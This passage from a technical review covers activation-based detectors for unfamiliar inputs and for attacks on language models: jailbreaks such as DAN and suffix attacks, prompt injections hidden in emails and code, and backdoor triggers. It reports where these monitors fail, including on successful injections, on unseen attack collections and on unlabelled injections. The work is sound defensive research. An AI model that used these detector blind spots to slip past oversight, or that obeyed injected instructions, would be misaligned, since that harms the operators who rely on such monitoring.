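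Later work casts further doubt on the geometric explanation. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) finds that neither BERT nor Llama spreads its word vectors evenly. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), some earlier conclusions about evenness rest on brittle measures, and vectors that form clusters can't always be spread perfectly evenly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that familiar inputs stay within a narrow cone and unfamiliar ones leave it. Liu and colleagues' detection scores don't depend on the explanation, but they give little reason to expect cosine distance to work equally well on every large model.

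### What averaging loses

Detection can be poor even when the reference data come from a single task. On the BBC summariser, Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles at the usual threshold. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to averaging the token vectors.

The score uses only the average of the token vectors, so two texts of the same length get the same score if their vectors have the same sum. In the two-token example, the vectors sum to about zero for both kinds of text. More reference data or a better covariance matrix would not help, because averaging removes the difference before the distance is computed.

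Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For a learned vector w, token s gets the weight

aₛ = exp(β zₛ·w) / Σₜ exp(β zₜ·w),

where zₛ is the token's vector and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. The pooled vector is z̄ = Σₛ aₛzₛ. The detector pools all the tokens of all the reference texts in the same way to get a vector μ, and computes (w·z̄ − w·μ)². It repeats this for many vectors w and adds up the results.

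If w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the two-token example, a familiar text with tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has products z·w of about 2 and −2, which give weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. Its pooled vector z̄ is about (0.96, 0.96), and w·z̄ is 1.93. An unfamiliar text with tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) has two products of about 0, so its tokens get equal weights and w·z̄ is 0. The reference consists of familiar texts, so w·μ is also 1.93. The squared difference between w·z̄ and w·μ is therefore 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one.

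AP-OOD learns its vectors from reference texts alone, by minimising the average score of those texts minus the sum of log ‖w‖² over all the vectors. Without the logarithms, setting every w to zero would minimise the average score, but the method couldn't distinguish between texts. The logarithms make training favour vectors that are as long as possible while the reference texts still have similar values of w·z̄. If β is 0, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many vectors as coordinates, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

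### How much better pooling helps

On the summariser's inputs, AP-OOD raised the AUROC for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.69 to 0.97. Across four unfamiliar sources, including Reddit posts and summaries of casual dialogues, the average AUROC rose from 0.884 to 0.989, and the average share of unfamiliar texts missed fell from 40% to 5%.

To isolate the effect of the weights, Hofmann and colleagues also kept the number of learned vectors fixed and changed only β. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC rose from 0.668 with β = 0 to 0.978 with β = 0.25, so averaging was a large part of the problem. However, in the few unfamiliar texts they examined, they could not trace the anomaly to a single token or a small set. The two-token example shows one way averaging can fail, but the differences in real articles may be spread across more tokens.

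Hofmann and colleagues used outside text to choose β and the number of vectors, so by Saghir's standard the method is partly supervised even when it learns only from reference texts. The choice of β probably matters little on this task, since every value from 0.25 to 2 gave an average AUROC above 0.95.

When the detectors scored the model's summaries instead of the articles, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.964 and Mahalanobis distance 0.860. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.627, far below the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues reported in 2022 for the same kind of score. It is not clear why the two results differ so much. Scoring the inputs is also much faster. For a batch of 32 texts, the encoder took about 28 milliseconds and AP-OOD about 7, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

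The gains were much smaller for a model that translates English into French. Across eight unfamiliar sources, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC from 0.710 to 0.748 on inputs and from 0.715 to 0.774 on outputs. It still missed 75% of unfamiliar texts on inputs and 70% on outputs. In the *AP-OOD* paper's headline results, the summarisation figure is for inputs, but the translation figure is for outputs.

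The training data for translation mix parliamentary proceedings, news and web text, so some of the "unfamiliar" sources are probably close to part of that mixture. AP-OOD's AUROC on inputs was only 0.56 for one set of news sentences and 0.63 for legal texts. Training AP-OOD with 100,000 web translations as examples of outliers raised the average AUROC on inputs to 0.883, but the figure for legal texts fell slightly, to 0.60. Outlier examples help most when they resemble the unfamiliar text that the detector will be used on.

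### A pretraining collection as the reference

Hofmann and colleagues also tested a much broader reference set, using Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They treated its training data, the Pile, as normal. The Pile contains web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. The detectors used only the activations of the inputs, and the model generated no text. The table gives the AUROC for each unfamiliar source. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the tokens of a text, and it needs no activations.

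| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis distance | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4chan posts | 0.353 | 0.651 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.547 | 0.483 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.755 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.757 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.776 | 0.867 |

Mahalanobis distance usually ranked posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, as more normal than text from the Pile itself. It is the standard distance on activations, but in this setting it also did worse on average than perplexity, which is computed from the model's own predictions.

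AP-OOD did much better, with an AUROC of 0.88 on 4chan, but it would still miss most 4chan posts if an operator could tolerate only a few false alarms. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the Pile, it missed 88% of the posts. A typical post scored as more unusual than a typical Pile text, but the most unusual 5% of the Pile scored as more unusual than most of the posts.

### What lies outside a very broad reference?

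Even the largest models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data", according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), so in principle some text always lies outside that data. But text outside the Pile is harder to identify by topic or style than text outside BBC news. Annual reports come from a source that Hofmann and colleagues count as unfamiliar, but web pages in the Pile may well include similar prose. None of the methods detected the reports well, as one would expect if such text is already largely familiar to the model.

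A distance score can also miss unfamiliar text when it fits a single mean and variance to reference data from many sources. Suppose the reference mixes three sources in equal shares, centred at −6, 0 and 6 on one coordinate, each with a variance of 1. The mixture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. An unfamiliar text at 3 is three standard deviations from the centre of the nearest source, but its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is only 3/5 = 0.6. A typical text from either outer source has a distance of 6/5 = 1.2. The unfamiliar text scores higher than only about a third of the reference, so the AUROC for such texts is about 0.33.

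The breadth of the reference data cannot fully explain the Pile results. Nearest-neighbour distance does not treat the reference data as a single cloud, yet its AUROC was only 0.39 on the 4chan posts and averaged 0.65 over the five sources. Like Mahalanobis distance, it used averaged token vectors. AP-OOD reached 0.88 on the same posts with the same reference data, so the activations contained useful information that the simpler scores lost. Breadth better explains the results on annual reports, where AP-OOD also did poorly, and the many 4chan posts that AP-OOD missed at a practical threshold.

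The breadth of the reference data matters more here than the breadth of the model's pretraining. The LLaMA models in Liu and colleagues' tests were also pretrained on a wide range of text, but the detector compared new texts with those from a single task. Broad pretraining may even help in that case, because it gives the model representations that separate many subjects.

Some shifts leave the inputs unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts a benchmark's scoring rule as part of the benchmark's distribution, and notes that a deployed model's task or safety policy can change. If a bank stops allowing its assistant to discuss mortgages, the questions about mortgages stay the same, so a detector fitted on traffic from before the change would still accept them.

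The five sources tested with Pythia cover only a small part of the text outside the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues question how well performance on a few datasets predicts the ability to detect unfamiliar text in general.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson avoid the problem of a very broad reference by testing only whether a request falls within an agent's job. They train their detector only on in-scope text, and it scores how the model's features change between layers.

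They pass the activations at each layer of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. After averaging each feature over the tokens, they discard features that are common in all kinds of text and keep the ten strongest. The detector then counts how often feature i at one layer occurs together with feature j at the next in the in-scope texts. From these counts it estimates the probability of each transition:

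p(j | i) = (C + α) / (N + αD).

C is the number of times the pair occurred, N is the total count for all pairs that start with i, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. A text's score is the average of −log p over its active pairs and over all layers. For example, with 16,000 features, α = 0.01 and N = 1,000, a pair that occurred 50 times contributes about 3.1, and a pair that never occurred contributes about 11.7.

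Transitions between features in neighbouring layers carry more information than the features alone. Shaheen and Mendelson got an average AUROC of 0.845 from single features and 0.916 from pairs in neighbouring layers, using a simple list of what had occurred in the in-scope text. Sequences of three features gave no further gain. The autoencoder also helped, as a different sequence model averaged 0.912 on the autoencoder's features but 0.753 on the strongest raw activations.

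With newsgroup posts as the reference, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.917 to 0.988 on four far shifts. It was weakest on IMDB film reviews. With the 2B model, it flagged 62% of the newsgroup posts when set to catch 95% of the reviews.

Results on near shifts varied widely. With one category of news as the reference and the others as unfamiliar, the 2B model's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98. On CLINC150, which has 150 known types of request, it fell to 0.739. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse to separate so many types, and the 9B model did reach 0.836. But the 9B model did worse on the news categories, so extra capacity does not explain all of the results. The CLINC150 reference is also far more varied than the one in Liu and colleagues' tests, which was half of the banking requests.

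Some of the errors come from the labels. With business news as the reference, one of the technology articles that the detector scored as most in-distribution reported a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. Its label in the dataset is science and technology, but it could just as easily be business news. No detector can score perfectly on such a split without learning how the labelers classified ambiguous articles.

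### Training on labelled unfamiliar text

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) reads activations while a model writes its answer. At each step, it stacks the most recent tokens' vectors from several layers into a matrix and measures how much they vary along their main directions. It then computes 22 summary numbers, such as the largest variances, the gaps between them and how closely their pattern resembles random noise. The idea is that unfamiliar input makes the activations less structured and more like noise. A small recurrent network processes the summaries in order and classifies the input as familiar or unfamiliar.

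Ettori and colleagues tested the recurrent network with general questions from WebQuestions as normal inputs and questions about European Union law as unfamiliar ones. On LLaMA 7B, its AUROC was 0.924. But they had trained it on labelled examples of both kinds of question, so the result shows how well it recognises a kind of unfamiliar input that it has already learned. Cosine distance, with no labelled legal questions, reached 0.920 on the same model, so the labels and the more elaborate method together added almost nothing. They added more on the 1B model, where the network scored 0.855 and cosine distance 0.819.

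### Comparing the predictions of two models

A detector can also ignore activations and use only the probabilities that models assign to a text. Zhang and colleagues compare a base model with a copy fine-tuned on the reference data:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

If fine-tuning makes a text a thousand times more probable, S is 0.001 and the text counts as familiar. If fine-tuning barely changes the probability, S stays near 1. Like the relative Mahalanobis distance, the ratio compares the reference with a broad background, which here comes from the base model. The ratio also largely cancels the effect of length, since a long text has a low probability under both models.

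Using Llama 2 7B, with newsgroup posts as the reference, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on three far shifts. On CLINC150, its AUROC was 0.917. An older detector that used Mahalanobis distance and the labels of the 150 known request types did better, at 0.982. Labels for normal data can therefore help even without examples of unfamiliar data.

On the same Gemma models, Shaheen and Mendelson compared the ratio, which uses outputs, with their own transition detector, which uses activations. The ratio scored higher on CLINC150 and on every far shift, where its AUROCs were above 0.99. But on the news categories it scored only 0.73 to 0.82, while the transition detector scored 0.81 to 0.98. Fine-tuning on one category of news may also make other news easier to predict, which would shrink the difference the ratio measures.

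The ratio can also do worse than plain probability on text that is improbable under both models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on legitimate text messages and used both scores to detect spam. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for plain probability. They attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which violate the assumption that unfamiliar text is still natural language. On a collection of company emails, where the spam was presumably closer to ordinary prose, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for plain probability.

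Short questions cause a different problem. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, with general questions as the unfamiliar input. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the model did needless arithmetic and answered "30". On two of the three sets of general questions, the ratio computed on the question alone had AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13, so general questions usually scored as more familiar than mathematical ones. Computing the ratio on the answer, given the question, raised these to 0.74 and 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, this version gave 0.39 and 0.13 on the same two sets, while the ratio for the answer alone gave 0.91 and 0.89. An operator would need some labelled examples to know which version to use.

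The table compares the main results. The AUROCs come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Reference data | Shift | Labels used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Cosine distance, frozen LLaMA 7B–65B (Liu and colleagues) | Film reviews or newsgroup posts | Other datasets | None | 0.990–0.999 |
| Cosine distance, frozen LLaMA 7B–65B (Liu and colleagues) | Half the types of banking or travel request | The other half | None | 0.887–0.976 |
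| Cosine distance, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B (Liu and colleagues) | Half the types of banking or travel request | The other half | Types of the normal requests | 0.964–0.978 |
| Mahalanobis distance, summariser inputs (Hofmann and colleagues) | BBC articles | Four other sources | None | 0.884 |
| AP-OOD, summariser inputs (Hofmann and colleagues) | BBC articles | Four other sources | Outside text, to choose settings | 0.989 |
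| AP-OOD, translation inputs (Hofmann and colleagues) | Mixed English–French sentence pairs | Eight other sources | Outside text, to choose settings | 0.748 |
| Mahalanobis distance, Pythia-160M inputs (Hofmann and colleagues) | The Pile | Five other sources | None | 0.678 |
| AP-OOD, Pythia-160M inputs (Hofmann and colleagues) | The Pile | Five other sources | None in fitting | 0.867 |
| Feature transitions, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Shaheen and Mendelson) | Newsgroup posts | Four other datasets | None | 0.917–0.988 |
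| Feature transitions, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Shaheen and Mendelson) | 150 types of request | Requests of other types | None | 0.739–0.836 |
| EigenTrack, LLaMA 7B (Ettori and colleagues) | General questions | Questions on EU law | Examples of both kinds | 0.924 |
| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | Newsgroup posts | Three other datasets | None | 1.000 |
| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 150 types of request | Requests of other types | None | 0.917 |

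## How well do activations reveal adversarial inputs?

Detectors of adversarial inputs compute many of the same distances as detectors of ordinary distribution shift, but some also learn from labelled attacks, which can greatly improve their scores. In a test on four models, a one-class detector fitted only on clean prompts caught 62–100% of jailbreaks, depending on the type of jailbreak and the model, and wrongly flagged 13–22% of clean prompts. Detectors trained on labelled attacks can reach AUROCs above 0.99 when the test attacks resemble the training ones. Both kinds of detector have missed more than half of the attacks in some tests.

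### Scoring the change from layer to layer

The one-class detector in that test is Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, by Min and colleagues. It assumes that an ordinary prompt's vectors change in a fairly regular way from one layer to the next, and that an attack disrupts this pattern as it pulls the model towards a different response. The detector needs 200 clean prompts for calibration, and then scores each new prompt before the model writes anything.

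It takes the vector h of the prompt's last token at each layer ℓ and subtracts it from the vector at the next layer:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.

In Llama 3 8B, this gives 32 difference vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The 200 clean prompts supply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every one of these numbers. The score of a layer is the length of its difference vector after standardising each coordinate i:

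sₗ = √( Σᵢ ((δₗᵢ − μₗᵢ) / σₗᵢ)² ).

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. It requires only one variance per coordinate, which can be estimated from 200 examples. Min and colleagues chose this scaling because attacks stand out most in coordinates that barely vary on clean text.

Each prompt now has one score per layer. The detector standardises these too, because their typical size differs between layers, and collects them in a list z. The list has 32 entries for Llama 3 8B and 48 for the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A second Mahalanobis distance, this time with a full covariance matrix Σ, measures how unusual the whole list is:

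D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄) ),

where z̄ is the average list for clean prompts. Two hundred examples give only a rough estimate of even this small matrix, so Min and colleagues regularise it with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This method blends the estimate with a simpler matrix that has no correlations, in proportions that it computes from the data.

Suppose the scores of two layers normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A prompt two standard deviations above average at both layers has a distance D of about 2.1, while a prompt two above at one layer and two below at the other has a distance of about 6.3. An unusual combination of layer scores can therefore trigger the detector even if no single score is extreme.

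To set the threshold, the detector leaves out each clean prompt in turn, refits Σ on the other 199 and scores the omitted prompt. It places the threshold so that 90% of these scores fall below it, which should give a false positive rate of 10%. In the jailbreak tests, the actual rate was 13.0% on Llama 3 8B, 16.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, 17.0% on Gemma 2 9B and 22.0% on Qwen2.5 14B. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a small sample, but that should also push some rates below 10%. Another possible cause is that the detector still uses the omitted prompt to compute the coordinates' means and standard deviations, which makes that prompt's score slightly too low.

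### Is it the attack or the harmful request?

Min and colleagues applied the detector to 50 DAN prompts, 50 prompts with a softer role-play framing, and 200 harmful requests with optimised suffixes. They also included 100 harmful requests with no attack framing as a control. The clean reference was a general collection of instructions. The table gives the share of prompts flagged, with the AUROC in brackets.

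| Input | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAN prompts | 92% (0.927) | 100% (0.955) | 100% (1.000) | 100% (0.988) |
| Optimised suffixes | 65.5% (0.864) | 84.5% (0.912) | 99% (0.976) | 99% (0.972) |
| Softer role-play | 62% (0.896) | 100% (0.968) | 94% (0.923) | 100% (0.979) |
| Plain harmful requests | 27% (0.647) | 65% (0.805) | 61% (0.842) | 92% (0.937) |
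| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama 3 8B, the detector flagged 27% of the plain harmful requests used as a control, only about twice its rate on clean prompts. Most of the 92% rate for DAN prompts must therefore come from the framing. On Qwen2.5 14B, it flagged 92% of the plain requests, and attack framing raised this only to 99% or 100%. The near-perfect rates on Qwen are weak evidence that the score detects attack framing, because the detector also flags nearly all plain harmful requests.

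The location of the deviations also suggests that framing and content produce separate signals. DAN prompts and suffixes caused the largest deviations in the first six layers, where Min and colleagues think unusual tokens disrupt early processing. For plain harmful requests, the largest deviations were in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 23.

Min and colleagues conclude that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. The results for the two Qwen models fit this, but the detector flagged slightly fewer plain requests on Gemma 2 9B than on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. It is also unclear whether the detector is responding to harm. A request for help with a crime differs from ordinary instructions in subject as well as intent, and the experiment had no matching set of harmless questions about crime. The 92% could therefore largely reflect an unfamiliar topic, in which case the detector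 would be doing ordinary OOD detection.

### Instructions hidden in emails and code

Min and colleagues studied prompt injections using 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each in a clean version, a version with an inserted instruction and a version with inserted malicious code. For each type, they calibrated on 80 clean examples and tested on the other 20, rotating until they had tested every example.

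The detector flagged every inserted instruction, in both settings and on all four models, with false positive rates of 13–19%. On Llama 3 8B, a clean email about a payment scored 3.5, below the threshold of 5.2. Adding an instruction to reply in a cipher raised the score to 19.0. Malicious code was harder to detect among programming questions, especially on Llama 3 8B, where the detector missed more than half. It caught 88% on Qwen2.5 7B and 91% on Gemma 2. In one case on Llama, the version with malicious code scored lower than the clean version (3.7 versus 4.2).

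The inserted instructions in the published examples are easy to spot because each begins with a bracketed label in capitals that marks it as an instruction to the assistant. No ordinary email would contain such a label. The label can't fully explain the detection results, since the missed code example also had one, but a real attacker would have good reason to leave it out.

Min and colleagues also checked whether the score simply rises with length. Longer inserted instructions raised it less, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.67, which rules out that explanation. The experiment didn't insert harmless sentences, such as a line about the weather, so it doesn't show how much those would raise the score.

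The calibration data must also match the setting. Min and colleagues report that general instructions, which they used as the reference for jailbreaks, do not work as the reference for emails or programming questions. A one-class detector learns only from examples of normal inputs, so with the wrong reference it can't distinguish an ordinary email from a malicious one.

### Safe text in a separate embedding model

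*Trust The Typical* also models only safe text, but Ganguly and colleagues get their vectors by passing each prompt through three small sentence-embedding models, separate from the model being protected. Replacing the protected model would not change any score. Their results therefore show what general-purpose text embeddings reveal about an attack, but not what happens inside the attacked model.

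The method computes four numbers per embedding model, all based on nearest neighbours. Two compare the new prompt only with the safe reference texts. Each safe text has a ball around it that reaches to its k-th nearest safe neighbour, and the method records whether the new prompt lies in any of these balls and how many contain it. For the other two numbers, the method draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test, then records whether any safe texts lie inside and what share of them do. A one-class model fitted on safe text turns the twelve numbers from the three embedding models into a score.

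A prompt's score thus depends on the other prompts in its batch. If a batch contains a hundred nearly identical attacks, the ball around each is tiny and probably contains no safe text. A single attack among ordinary prompts gets a larger ball that may well contain some. On four collections of toxic or otherwise harmful text, the full method had false positive rates of 0.1–1.6% at 95% recall. The rates were 21–35% when it used only the two numbers that don't depend on the other test prompts. An operator who screens prompts one at a time should probably expect rates closer to the higher range.

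Results on harmful requests and jailbreaks were much weaker than on toxic text, even with all four numbers. Ganguly and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. It got an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.862 on JailbreakBench, 0.810 on HarmBench, and 0.580 on the hardest of the six collections. At 95% recall, the false positive rate was 17% on AdvBench and between 45% and 88% on the other five.

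The method can detect harmful requests even when they are disguised. Ganguly and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a jailbreak that rewrites such requests as a student's innocent questions. They take this as evidence that the method works whenever the reference data is truly safe. But prompts from one rewriting procedure probably resemble one another, which would also shrink the balls around them. Every method they tried performed at chance when separating preferred from rejected answers in a dataset where both contain profanity.

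Simpler scores on the same kind of embedding could fail badly on attacks. A mixture of Gaussians fitted directly to one embedding model's vectors had an AUROC of 0.274 on AdvBench, so it usually ranked the harmful requests as more normal than the safe prompts.

### Following the answer through the layers

Another one-class test uses how the model's answer develops across layers instead of its raw activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained "lenses", small maps that predict the next token from the activations at a given layer. For a multiple-choice question, they recorded the probability of each answer option at every layer, a sequence they call a trajectory.

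An outlier detector fitted only on clean trajectories compared how isolated each new trajectory was with how isolated its 20 nearest neighbours were. The attack was always the same sentence, which told the model to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

In tests by Pettyjohn and colleagues on ten tasks, the mean AUROC was 0.834 for GPT-2, 0.893 for Llama 3 8B and 0.889 for Llama 3 70B. The weak results came mainly from questions about science and logic. On one set of science questions, the AUROC for the 70B model was only 0.67. All three models had a mean AUROC of 0.997 on five of the tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but the researchers selected these five because an earlier study had reported near-perfect detection on them.

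One possible reason is that a task like sentiment classification has the same few answers every time, so clean trajectories look alike. The answer options in science questions change with each question, so clean trajectories vary more and an attack stands out less. This would be the same problem that a broad reference set causes when detecting ordinary distribution shift.

The test also favours the detector because the attack nearly always worked. It switched the answer to the planted option in a median of 93% of examples per task on the 8B model and 100% on the 70B model. The trajectory consists of answer probabilities, so it directly reflects this switch. The detector might do much worse on an injection that doesn't change the answer, such as one that asks the model to send an email.

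### What labelled attacks add

Min and colleagues compared their one-class score with LLMScan, an earlier detector that learns from labelled attacks. LLMScan skips each layer in turn and measures how this changes the model's scores for the first output token. It also replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures the change in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A small neural network learns to distinguish clean prompts from attacks using these measurements. Min and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of model and attack type, using 70% of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

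LLMScan's AUROC was between 0.991 and 1.000 on all four models for DAN prompts, role-play and optimised suffixes, and between 0.981 and 0.999 for plain harmful requests. But the DAN and role-play figures each rest on only about 15 test prompts. These prompts share a style with the 35 or so used for training, so they are much easier to recognise than a new kind of attack would be.

LLMScan outperformed the one-class score by an average of 0.16 on Llama 3 8B and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B. The gap was largest for plain harmful requests on Llama, where LLMScan reached 0.986 and the one-class score reached 0.647. Llama's internal computation therefore carries information about harmful content that the one-class score doesn't capture.

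Labels may not account for the whole difference, because LLMScan also takes different measurements. It runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took 5 to 25 seconds, while the one-class detector adds almost nothing to the single run the model needs anyway. Min and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of labels in another experiment, which tested backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger in the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, the one-class detector missed 9.4% of triggered attacks. A neural network trained on the same layer scores with labelled attacks missed 5.6%, even though each test used a type of trigger missing from its training data. Labels helped there, but far less than the LLMScan comparison might suggest.

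### Nearest neighbours with labels

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses labels more simply. It stores the last-token activations of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs, including images. For a new input, the detector finds the k most similar stored examples at each layer and computes the share that are malicious. It averages these shares over a range of layers and compares the result with a threshold. For example, if k = 5 and an input has four, five and three malicious neighbours at three layers, its score is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8.

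A one-class nearest-neighbour detector flags inputs that are far from every reference example. *SALLIE* uses distance to select the neighbours, then computes the score from their labels alone. An input unlike any stored example is therefore still classified as benign if the nearest examples are benign.

Azov and colleagues tested three small models that accept text and images. They chose layers and thresholds so that the detector flagged at most 0.1% of benign inputs in a validation set, then measured errors on separate test data.

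| Errors on the test data | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-3.5 | SmolVLM2 2.2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text jailbreaks missed | 20% | 39% | 30% |
| Text injections missed | 25% | 32% | 76% |
| Image jailbreaks missed | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Image injections missed | 32% | 0% | 59% |
| Benign text flagged | 6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Benign images flagged | 0% | 11% | 0% |

These miss rates look worse than those of Min and colleagues' one-class detector on most jailbreaks, but the false positive rates are also much lower in most cases. A detector allowed to flag 13–22% of clean prompts can use a far lower threshold and so miss fewer attacks. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so comparing them cannot show how much the labels help.

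The threshold was itself a serious problem. A limit of 0.1% on the validation data became 6% for text on Gemma and 11% for images on Phi. In a variant for images on Phi, Azov and colleagues kept a set of layers and neighbours chosen jointly for two models and adjusted only the threshold. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.99, so the inputs had already been ranked well.

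Averages over several sources of attacks also hid a complete failure on one of them. On Gemma, the detector caught 99% of the image injections from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, called Astra. On Phi, it caught all 140. When the detector used the average of all tokens' activations instead of the last token's, it caught 76% of the Astra attacks on Gemma. Gemma's activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the detector missed it with the token and threshold that had looked best on the validation data.

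For text, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate in this comparison than reading activations. Azov and colleagues asked this small commercial model to judge each prompt, and it missed 7% of text jailbreaks and 1% of text injections and flagged no benign text. This requires an extra call to another model, whereas *SALLIE* reuses activations from one pass through a model that the operator hosts.

### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

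Operators care most about the attacks that work, and these can be the hardest to detect. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five methods on the open models Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, with 2,000 injections per model. Another language model judged twice whether each injected instruction had been followed, with a further check where the judgments were unclear or disagreed. Qwen followed 800 of the injected instructions and Gemma followed 569. All five methods used the same 1,000 benign prompts for comparison, in the same format as the attacks.

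None of the methods is a one-class detector, and they differ in what they learned from. PIShield is a linear classifier on the last token's activations, trained on clean and injected prompts. A probe based on the "J-lens", which translates activations into words the model might be about to use, was trained on the same two classes. The exposure probe learned to recognise whether an agent had just received an injection. Attention Tracker measures how much the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. It uses synthetic attacks to choose which parts of the attention mechanism to read. The role probe was trained on labelled message types, not attacks. It measures how closely the external text resembles a system message, which carries the operator's instructions.

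Over all attacks together, the AUROCs ranged from 0.683 to 0.935, well below LLMScan's figures on jailbreaks. The table separates the attacks by outcome.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
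| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield had the best overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935, but most of the attacks included in that figure had failed. On successful attacks, its AUROC was 0.821 on Gemma and only 0.637 on Qwen. The J-lens probe was close to chance on Gemma's successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to refuse. A detector trained on the presence of injections would then give its highest scores to the least dangerous ones. Attention Tracker did better on successful attacks than on failed ones, perhaps because a model can follow an injected instruction only if it draws on the text that contains it.

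The wording of the attacks complicates this explanation. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions that worked, which end with a directive to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (about 41%) but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen (about 7%). A method could therefore separate the two groups on Gemma partly by reacting to the directive. The exposure probe may have done this, since its advantage on successful attacks was 0.24 on Gemma but 0.06 on Qwen. Attention Tracker is less likely to have done so, since its advantage was about 0.25 on both models.

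Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to a single prompt format, so their figures can't be used to rank the original detectors. But they cite a concurrent study of six other models that found a similar pattern. Its probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000. The same probe's score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which injections would succeed, while a probe trained on whether injections succeeded reached 0.953.

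## Do the high scores on attacks survive new attacks and fairer tests?

Attack detectors lose much of their advantage when the test attacks come from a collection outside their training data. Labelled probes with an AUROC above 0.99 in ordinary tests score between 0.83 and 0.92 on new collections. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of requests, even detectors with a high AUROC miss most jailbreaks. But scores on new attacks remain well above chance, so activations carry some information that transfers between collections.

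### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 public datasets, most of which have only one label. For example, the Enron emails are all harmless, and a collection of attempts to extract a password is entirely malicious. A probe can classify such prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, even if it has learned nothing about attacks.

This raises scores under ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the probe trains on prompts from every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds. The table gives the AUROC over all test prompts together.

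| Model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop in AUROC is between 0.080 and 0.165. Part of it may come from pooling the results of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe scores a whole dataset too high or too low, the pooled AUROC falls even if the probe ranks that dataset's prompts correctly. But the ranking within datasets was sometimes poor too. In the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

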